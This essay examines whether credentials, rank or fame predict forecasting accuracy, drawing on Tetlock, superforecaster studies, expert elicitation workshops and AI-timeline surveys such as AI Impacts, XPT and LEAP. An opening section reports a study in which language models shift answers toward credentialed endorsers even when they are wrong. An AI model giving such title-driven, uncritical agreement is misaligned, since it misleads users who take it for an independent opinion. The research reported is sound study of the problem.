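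Some of the changes had little to do with rank. In the table, a student's endorsement lowered the model's accuracy even when the student was right. Another model, Qwen-2.5-14B, did better on algebra with wrong endorsements than with none, though the improvement shrank as the endorser's rank rose. Perhaps adding any line to a question changes a model's answers.

A model that gets 54% of medical questions right can reasonably follow a physician, since a real physician presumably gets more of them right and copying one would usually improve the model's answers. The prompts contained no sign that these physicians were wrong half the time. But this works because a physician's training covers the answers to medical exam questions. Nobody's training covers the date of AGI, so a model that gives a title as much weight when predicting that date would make its forecasts worse, or at least no better.

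Mammen and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between answers written in an expert's style and answers written in a beginner's style. When they subtracted this difference while the model answered questions in which physicians endorsed wrong answers, its accuracy moved back towards the level without endorsements. The answers used to find the difference included no job titles, so the models seem to process expert-sounding prose and an expert's title in partly the same way. A forecast in confident technical language might therefore influence a model even if the user doesn't say who made it.

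The largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the most capable commercial models may behave differently. The researchers also read each answer directly from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, so even models designed to reason step by step could not write out their reasoning, which might have helped them notice that an endorsement was wrong.

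If larger models behave the same way, a user who asks whether a Nobel laureate is right about AGI arriving by 2028 may get an answer that leans towards 2028 because of the prize. The user might mistake this for an independent second opinion when it is closer to uncritical agreement. The user could see how much the answer depends on the title by asking again with the forecast attributed to an unknown student.

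## Whether credentials predict accuracy outside AI

People and chatbots give extra weight to titles. Researchers have checked whether people with titles, rank or fame are more accurate about politics, ecology, cancer biology and economics, where the answers are usually known sooner than for questions about AI.

### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years measuring how well political experts forecast. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and collected about 82,000 probability estimates from them. A typical question listed three possible outcomes, such as a government's debt rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert divided 100% among them.

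Tetlock compared the experts with simple rules. One gave each of the three futures the same probability. Others predicted that nothing would change or that the latest trend would continue. The experts did little if any better than the equal-probability rule, and clearly worse than the best statistical models.

Tetlock found that a doctorate, long experience or access to secret information made almost no difference to how accurately experts forecast. Specialists on a region did no better than experts on other subjects who followed the news about it. Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, summarise the result as showing that professional background and status did not make experts more accurate, but the way they reasoned did matter. Tetlock distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes",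 who combine many smaller ideas and expect to be wrong fairly often. The foxes forecast better than the hedgehogs, but less accurately than the best statistical models.

The famous experts did worse than the obscure ones, mainly because they were more overconfident. Tetlock thought journalists prefer hedgehogs, who tell a simple story without hesitating. This fits the experiments in which confident advisers had more influence when nobody knew their track record. Fame might also make people overconfident by rewarding them for bold claims. Under either explanation, frequent television appearances are no reason to trust an expert's forecasts.

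### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, one of five teams in a four-year forecasting tournament. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, paid for the tournament. Each year the project named its most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them together in small teams. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, executives of Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, say the project's forecasts were 35 to 72% more accurate than those of the other four teams.

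The project is better known for the claim that superforecasters beat professional intelligence analysts by about 30%, even though the analysts could read secret reports. The claim reached the public in November 2013, when the columnist David Ignatius attributed it to a participant in the project. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler don't know what data he had seen. People usually support the claim with a study by Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, but fewer than a fifth of the questions in that study had closed when Ignatius wrote.

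Goldstein's study covered 139 questions between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. The analysts traded contracts in an internal prediction market. Each contract paid out if a given event happened, so its price served as a probability. Goldstein compared these prices with forecasts that the Good Judgment Project had made by combining the answers of thousands of volunteers, only a few dozen of whom were superforecasters. The project's formula gave more weight to volunteers with better past accuracy, more expertise and certain psychological traits, then moved the result towards 0% or 100%. The combined forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

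Moving a group's average forecast towards 0% or 100% can make it more accurate, because each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. Suppose that events to which a group gives an average of 70% happen 84% of the time. The group's expected Brier score on these events is 0.152. Squaring the odds turns 70% into about 84% and lowers the expected score to 0.131, a 14% improvement, without any member of the group learning anything new.

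Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin spent about two weeks reviewing the studies that bear on the claim for *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They concluded that the method of combining forecasts explained part of the 34.7% gap. When the volunteers also forecast in a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in their own market, and the simple average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team had also picked its best-scoring formula after seeing the results, although several others came within 2% of it.

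Leech and Yagudin at first described the winning side as superforecasters. After a commenter objected, they checked with Good Judgment and added a correction in March 2022 saying that the study had never tested a group made up only of superforecasters. Good Judgment does have some indirect evidence that superforecasters might also have beaten the analysts, since a market of superforecasters did about as well as the same formula in the year after the one studied. But this inference combines results from different years and different sets of questions, and Good Judgment is not a neutral judge because it sells superforecasts.

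The analysts in the market may not have been experts on the questions either. Another commenter on the review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble for fun. The market's users were also a small group of volunteers, as Mandel (2019) notes in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports*, and may have been better with numbers than the average analyst. So the study can't show how superforecasters compare with either typical analysts or specialists.

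Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that compared skilled forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. Only one study, which was unpublished, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. This is weak support for the idea that superforecasters beat experts. But even a tie would matter to anyone choosing an adviser by credentials, because it would mean that some people who lack the relevant degree or job can forecast as well as those who have it.

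### What colleagues expect of one another

Laypeople may be bad at judging credentials, so it is useful to know whether experts can identify the best people in their own field. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this with 123 specialists in health, ecology and biosecurity (keeping out foreign pests and diseases) at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand. Some were newcomers, and others had up to fifty years of experience and more than 200 publications.

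At each workshop, participants briefly described their training, experience and current job. They then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well each person would do on test questions about the workshop's subject. Burgman and colleagues measured a person's status by the average rating the others gave them.

The participants then answered between five and ten questions whose answers the researchers could look up, for instance in unpublished experimental results. For each question, they gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the true value. After seeing one another's answers, and in most cases discussing them, they answered again in private. Burgman and colleagues measured how far each best guess was from the true value, adjusting for the questions' different scales.

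In the table, a positive correlation with accuracy means that the people with higher ratings came closer to the truth. (The paper uses the opposite sign.)

| Workshop | People scored | Rating and years of experience | Rating and accuracy, first answers | Rating and accuracy, second answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 0.55 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 0.49 | −0.22 | 0.01 |
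| Frog ecology | 13 | 0.51 | −0.19 | 0.47 |
| Public health | 25 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| Risk analysis | 20 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Colleagues clearly expected experienced people to do well. Their ratings also tended to rise with publications and qualifications, though less consistently. The correlation with publications was 0.5 or more in two workshops and slightly negative in one. People rated themselves much as others rated them, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.94. In two workshops, most participants hardly knew one another and had only introductions of about a minute to judge by, but they still agreed about who would do well.

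None of the correlations between status and accuracy was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues conclude that status can't identify the most accurate people. That conclusion is fair, but the results don't show that status is worthless. Most of the correlations in the table are positive, and with 13 to 25 people in a workshop, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.55 to be significant. The average correlation, weighted by workshop size, is about 0.18 for each set of answers, which falls just short of significance even when the workshops are pooled.

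If 0.18 is right, someone who always chose the higher-rated of two of these experts would get the more accurate one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because a score on five or ten questions depends a good deal on luck. If people's scores on one such set of questions had a correlation of only 0.25 with their scores on another, the measured correlation between status and accuracy would be half the true one (√0.25 = 0.5), so a measured 0.18 would imply a true correlation of 0.36. Even then, status would leave most of the differences in accuracy unexplained.

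Burgman and colleagues also report that the average of a group's answers after discussion was usually at least as accurate as the answers of its best-regarded member. But they took that member's answers from before the discussion, and accuracy improved after discussion in every workshop, so some of the group's advantage came from the discussion. They advise testing experts before relying on them. Methods that weight experts by their answers to test questions start from the same idea.

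### Titles, publications and rank

Most of Burgman's questions were about facts that somebody already knew. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, instead asked 76 people about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. The questions included the number of coral-eating starfish that divers would count at one reef and the number of days the water would be warmer than 28°C. Only 13 of the 14 questions could be scored, because during the study the authorities changed how they recorded stranded turtles.

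Participants with the title of professor or doctor were no more accurate than those without. Affiliation, age and previous work as an expert adviser on the reef made no clear difference either, and years of experience and self-rated knowledge did not predict accuracy. Participants had also nominated colleagues as experts or as knowledgeable novices, but the most accurate participants had received neither nomination. The 13 nominated experts who took part may have been slightly more accurate than the six nominated novices, but the groups were too small to tell.

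Publishing did seem to help with calibration. Participants gave ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time. The 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report came closer to this than the 22 who had not. The difference between the two groups' medians was 0.154, or two of the 13 questions (one, according to the paper). But people with many publications were no better calibrated than people with a few.

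Hemming and colleagues compared the participants in so many ways that one or two differences could have appeared by chance. The strongest difference they found was between men and women. The women's ranges contained the truth 81% of the time at the median, compared with 61% for the men's. In a study of cancer researchers, however, women forecast less accurately than men. The result for publications could also be specific to the reef study.

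The largest test of academic rank comes from economics. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) paid online workers to do a dull task under 15 different schemes, such as a bonus for good work. The aim was to learn who could best predict which schemes would work (Slate Star Codex, *SSC Journal Club*, 2016). The forecasters included 208 academic experts, along with doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and members of the public.

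In DellaVigna and Pope's study, the average of the experts' forecasts was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. But the experts' citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments did not correlate with their accuracy. The forecasters found these results surprising. Effort, confidence and performance on some of the questions predicted accuracy better. DellaVigna and Pope used these measures to pick a group of non-experts who then beat the experts on other questions.

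As a group, the academic experts beat the non-experts only at predicting the size of the effects. The non-experts ranked the schemes just as well. If three bonus schemes raise output by 10, 20 and 30%, someone who predicts 5, 10 and 15% has the sizes wrong but the order right. An employer who just wants to know which scheme works best needs only the order.

Wintle and colleagues gave 25 people, most of them in psychology, 25 published social science findings that other researchers had since tried to replicate. Participants estimated the chance that each attempt had succeeded. Their average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 84% of the findings.

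Education, publications and research experience had no detectable link with accuracy, but some signs of statistical skill were linked to it. Participants who had taken more statistics courses or scored higher on a short numeracy test tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of about 0.4. So did those who had registered a study plan in advance. These results are tentative because the study had only 25 participants and made many comparisons. It also provides almost no evidence about seniority, since 15 participants were graduate students and only one was senior.

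One study did find that a measure of academic success predicted accuracy. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, asked 138 cancer experts to forecast attempts to repeat well-known experiments on mice. On average, the experts gave a 75% chance that a repeat would find a statistically significant effect like the original. All five attempts with results available by the time of publication had failed.

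Experts with a higher h-index made more accurate forecasts. A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers that have each been cited at least 20 times. The correlation between h-index and accuracy was only 0.15, so h-index explains about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Every attempt failed, so anyone who gave low probabilities of success would have scored well. The highly cited researchers gave lower probabilities, but the study can't show whether they would also have recognised an experiment that was going to succeed.

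The same problem affects the study's finding about specialists. When forecasting whether an effect would be significant, experts had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.61 on the experiments closest to their own work and 0.52 on the others. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The gap between the two groups of experiments could be chance, but the scores show no sign that specialists had an advantage. Experts were more optimistic about research in their own area, perhaps because they believed in it.

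### Why a credential may fail to show

These studies mostly compare people who are already qualified, and that alone weakens any correlation. Let r be the correlation between knowledge and accuracy in the whole population, and let u be the spread of knowledge in the tested group as a fraction of the spread in the population. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation within the group will be

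ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose that r is 0.6 and that knowledge varies a quarter as much among specialists as among people in general. The correlation among specialists is then 0.15 / √0.6625, or about 0.18, which is also the average in Burgman's workshops. A degree could therefore be a good reason to prefer an ecologist to a plumber on a question about frogs, but help little in choosing between two ecologists.

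This can't be the whole explanation, since Burgman's participants ranged from beginners to people with fifty years of experience. Many experts also get little chance to learn from their mistakes. Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skills of firefighters and nurses, tried to settle their disagreement about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people develop reliable intuitions only when their work contains regular patterns that let them predict what will happen next and they have long practice with quick, clear feedback.

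Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein thought that stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not, however experienced they are. They also warned that people can feel sure of an intuition when neither condition holds, so an expert's confidence doesn't show that she has the skill.

Feedback is scarce even in some professions that exist to make judgements about the future. In *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that American intelligence agencies did not systematically score their own estimates. An analyst could be promoted for decades without learning how often the events she called likely had happened. Cancer biologists also rarely see anyone repeat an experiment exactly.

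Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a forecaster who lacks good feedback can still use statistics. But someone can know a subject without knowing how to put probabilities on its future. Hemming and colleagues distinguish knowledge of a field from the ability to apply it to new situations and the ability to express it, and its limits, in numbers. Universities mostly test knowledge of the field, and knowledgeable people can still fall short when they put numbers on what they know. In the reef study, the median participant's 80% ranges contained the truth only 69% of the time.

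Detailed knowledge may even make forecasts less accurate. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the cancer specialists thought about the particulars of each experiment and neglected how often such experiments succeed. Researchers at the drug company Amgen had already reported that they could not reproduce 89% of the cancer studies they tried. Someone who knew only this, and gave each of the five experiments an 11% chance of success, would have had a Brier score of 0.012. That score is partly luck, because all five failed, but if two had succeeded it would have been 0.32, still far better than the experts' actual score on significance.

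### Where experts do better

Weather forecasters are the standard example of experts who improve with experience. Burgman and colleagues attribute this to feedback that is personal, immediate and hard to dispute. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain under her own name knows by the next evening whether it rained. She makes hundreds of these forecasts a year, so she can check and correct her calibration. A senior weather forecaster's experience is a fairly good sign of accuracy because it includes thousands of scored forecasts.

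Experts also usually beat people who know little about the subject. Burgman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which experts estimated facts in their own field better than laypeople did. In the cancer study, experts forecast statistical significance better than graduate students and young researchers did, with a Brier score of 0.43 against 0.51 (lower is better) on the three experiments that both groups forecast. But the students and young researchers forecast the size of the effects at least as well. Tetlock's experts, despite their failures, did much better than undergraduates who had read a short briefing.

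Knowledge helped the volunteers in the Good Judgment Project too. The project's researchers, quoted in OODA Loop's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions?*, found that open-mindedness and skill at spotting patterns predicted accuracy especially when the forecaster also knew about politics. Training in probability and working in teams also helped. A superforecaster without a degree in politics may still have read a great deal about it.

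The more recent *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics that had resolved by mid-2025. Domain experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did far better than educated members of the public. Effort may explain part of that gap, because the tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguing their case. A layperson who has thought about a question for five minutes still has good reason to move towards either group's forecast, but this result gives her no reason to prefer the credentialed experts to the superforecasters.

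## How well AI researchers, superforecasters and company leaders have forecast AI

People had been predicting human-level AI for decades before anyone scored their predictions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 forecasts of when it would arrive. The experts disagreed widely with one another, and as a group their predicted dates were similar to those of non-experts. Both groups most often predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. Newer forecasts also resembled older ones that had already proved wrong.

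Some of the 95 dates were still in the future, so the comparison couldn't show which individuals were right. But if experts had known something useful about timing, their dates should have differed from other people's, or at least agreed more with one another. Twenty years is also a comfortable forecast because it is near enough to interest an audience but too far away to check soon.

Armstrong and Sotala could study only forecasts that people had chosen to make, but a survey can also reach researchers who would never have volunteered one. Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The median expert gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

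### Four surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, led by Katja Grace. It asks people who have recently published at leading conferences when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks some of them when "full automation of labour" will be feasible, meaning that machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

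*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 survey. AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, gives its main results. Each date below is the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

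| Survey | Researchers | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Between 2016 and 2024, AI researchers' expected wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years to 18. The date they expected barely moved in the first six years, then came forward by 13 years between surveys in the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. ChatGPT came out between those two surveys, so the researchers were probably reacting to a release they had not foreseen.

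The wording of the questions can affect forecasts as much as new developments in AI do. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance that it would happen within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, answers to the first wording put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and answers to the second put it 34 years away. That 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift since the previous survey. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

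The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is even larger. In 2023, researchers predicted that machines would be able to do every job 69 years after they could do every task, and in 2024 the gap was 56 years. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecasts differ. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first considered several jobs one at a time, including one they thought would be among the last that machines would master, which may have made full automation seem further off.

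In the first survey, described in a 2018 paper, neither seniority nor citations predicted the dates researchers gave. Where they had studied mattered more, though. In the first three surveys, researchers with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. Nobody can yet say whose forecasts are right, so the senior researchers may still turn out to be more accurate. But in 2016, a layperson who listened only to the most cited researchers would probably have heard much the same dates as one who listened to everybody.

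One of the most quoted answers from the 2023 survey is the median respondent's 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods reports the same median among people who had, at most, discussed the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a few times. AI Impacts uses this to show that the 5% did not come from worried people being more willing to take part. That is a good defence of the sample, but it also suggests that the figure doesn't depend on much specialist knowledge. AI Impacts says that people should treat these forecasts as rough estimates. By December 2024 the median had risen to 10%.

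### Checking the researchers against events

The surveys also cover narrower tasks, some of which AI can now do. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 2016 survey's 32 milestones against what AI could do by 2023, and concluded that on the whole the researchers had got the pace "just right". By then AI was writing high school essays, but it couldn't yet fold laundry or play Angry Birds as well as the survey required. An overall verdict can be accurate even if many individual dates were badly wrong in opposite directions.

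The researchers did worse in 2022. That survey closed in early August, about four months before ChatGPT came out. They expected it to be years before AI could write a high school history essay or answer simple factual questions better than an expert, but within months ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do such things. Their forecasts had moved later since the 2016 survey for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare.

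The largest miss so far may be in the December 2024 survey. Todd reports that the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the solution, and doing so could take years. If the solution holds, the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

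The researchers could give a median date of 2054 and still think 2026 possible, and many of them had probably never considered the question before. Only about 10% of the people AI Impacts contacted replied. It also thinks that staff at the leading AI companies were under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it finds people to survey. Employees who had seen unreleased models might have given earlier dates, though the evidence from LEAP, below, suggests that working in the industry affects forecasts less than one might expect.

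### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

AI Impacts paid researchers for answering, whether or not their forecasts proved right, while the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) rewarded accuracy. The XPT ran for four months in 2022 and had 169 participants. Hadshar, in a post written with the institute, says that 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The experts came from several fields, and in the comparison below the institute scored them only on questions about their own field, so the expert results on AI come from far fewer than 89 people.

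By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* describes the results and, for four questions about AI, gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
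| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more on all four questions. The olympiad result surprised them most. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that the experts had expected a gold medal in 2030, about eight years after the forecast. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, after about three years.

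On the olympiad question, the superforecasters did slightly worse than the experts on the Brier score (0.95 against 0.84) but much worse on the logarithmic score (−3.77 against −2.45).

Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The superforecasters were closer on both measures because they expected less technological change than the experts did. They had also expected less change in AI, which made their forecasts less accurate there.

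Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly level with the bottom 3% of participants.

The typical expert or superforecaster also did no better overall than two simple rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One rule predicted no change, and the other continued the current trend. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, however, the no-change rule would have failed badly.

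The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, a far larger gap than the one between experts and superforecasters. Weak evidence suggests that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The questions in XPT were three years old by the time the institute scored them. The institute began LEAP in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. It puts new questions to the same people every month so that it can compare their forecasts as the outcomes become known. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the panel has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also answer the questions.

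These groups of experts give similar forecasts. When the institute compared each pair of groups on questions about AI progress, 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. This is evidence against the common belief that economists expect little from AI while people in the industry expect a lot. But only 20 of the panel's 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so the panel could miss a difference between those companies' staff and everyone else.

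For one of LEAP's best-known results, the institute described three scenarios for 2030 and asked experts what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the closest to reality. The average answer was 23% for the rapid scenario, in which AI compresses years of research into days. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but corrected it after readers objected. The figure is an expected share of votes and can't be scored as a probability, because an expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario also expects most of the panel to choose another.

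AI has already exceeded several of LEAP's other forecasts. In late 2025, the panel predicted the best score that AI would reach on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

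Todd gives a much higher figure for the same benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's article points out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% would be eight problems, so the two figures differ by three. The benchmark's problems also change over time, which may explain the difference. On either figure, AI had far exceeded the median expert's forecast of 14%, or about two problems. But the jump may have been smaller than it looks, because the same reader says earlier models had solved three problems between them, though only one each, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total.

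FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, is a clearer case. Only 23% of LEAP's experts and 6% of the public thought that AI would master it by the end of 2030. Todd says that AI scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panellists also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, and it could do so by April.

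The panel also underestimated some real-world effects. Most members expected AI to help with 4% of work by the end of 2025, roughly the same as a year earlier, but the actual figure was 5.7%. The superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters have so far been right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

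According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by spring 2026 both the experts and the superforecasters on the panel expected AI to have a greater impact than they did nine months earlier.

### Todd's comparison and the company leaders

Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had, and that the public did about as badly as the superforecasters. He judged company leaders to be the main group that was too optimistic, though only slightly. Someone who expected what the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done "pretty well".

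Todd chose the questions himself and is a member of the LEAP panel, so he was grading his own forecasts as well as his rivals'. He also had an interest in finding that company hype was nearly right, because many readers had dismissed his March 2025 article, which argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, as hype of that kind. He is open about his own mistakes, though. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, and he predicted that it would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, a score it had passed a year early. Of the five formal forecasts he graded, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow.

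His explanation for his mistakes probably applies to other people too. AI progress sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. If a benchmark score doubles at a steady rate, it takes as long to go from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, but the first gain looks negligible.

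The leaders' own forecasts are hard to grade, because most are vague or cover dates that have not yet passed. In December 2024, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, which did not happen. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost everything, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. In May 2025, Amodei said that AI could raise unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. LEAP's median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs to grow by 2% by 2030, which is slower growth than the past trend but a much milder effect than Amodei warned of.

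Under Todd's rule, events can take up to three times as long as the leaders forecast. Musk's forecast would then have until the end of 2027, and Amodei's forecast of 2027 would have until about 2034. The rule may be a useful correction for product announcements over six months, but over several years it adds so much time that hardly any forecast could fail soon. XPT's experts erred in the other direction by a factor of 2.7, expecting the olympiad medal to take eight years when it took three.

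The leaders also had a commercial reason to predict rapid progress whatever they expected, so their forecasts have looked good partly because AI improved quickly. We can't tell from eighteen months of fast progress how accurate they would have been in a slow period.

The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, is more useful to check because it gives detailed events and dates. Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts and cites the project's own estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, an event placed 30 months after the scenario's start would take 33 to 43 months. The scenario described the course of events that its writers thought single most likely, and they thought delay was more likely than acceleration, so a modest lag is roughly what they would have predicted.

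*AI 2027*, which its critics thought far too aggressive, still underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The critics could easily have made the same mistake, since revenue doesn't depend only on how capable AI becomes.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

A survey for 2025 tested people who expected fast progress in AI, the group that Todd's results suggest might have forecast better. The website AI Digest recruited 421 forecasters, mainly through its newsletter and X, and Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, analysed their results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the forecasters expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They were also fairly junior, and although 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, most of those had five years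 or less.

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too cautious on two and too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. Some had expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to rise quickly because companies work hard to improve them. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems had held scores down, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems. A model that hadn't already seen the answers may therefore have been unable to reach the 88% they forecast. If so, their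 error was more about the benchmark than about AI progress.

The FrontierMath forecast deserves less credit than the table suggests. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that scored 24%, when the previous best had been 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that among people who answered before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was lower than the score o3 had reached before the year began. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts, which raised the combined median.

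Beyond benchmarks, the forecasters' results were mixed. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. OpenAI raised its official rating of the danger from its models in all three areas where the forecasts could be scored. The median forecasts had put the chances of the three increases at 60%, 30% and 65%. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' skill.

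Respondents to the 2022 deference survey most often named Ajeya Cotra as the person whose timelines they followed. She came third out of the 421 forecasters. That ranking is a better reason to listen to her than her former job at a large funder, at least on what AI will do in the next year. Forecasters who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 did no better overall than those who expected it later. The group with earlier timelines predicted higher benchmark scores, which made their forecasts more accurate on Cybench but less accurate on SWE-bench Verified.

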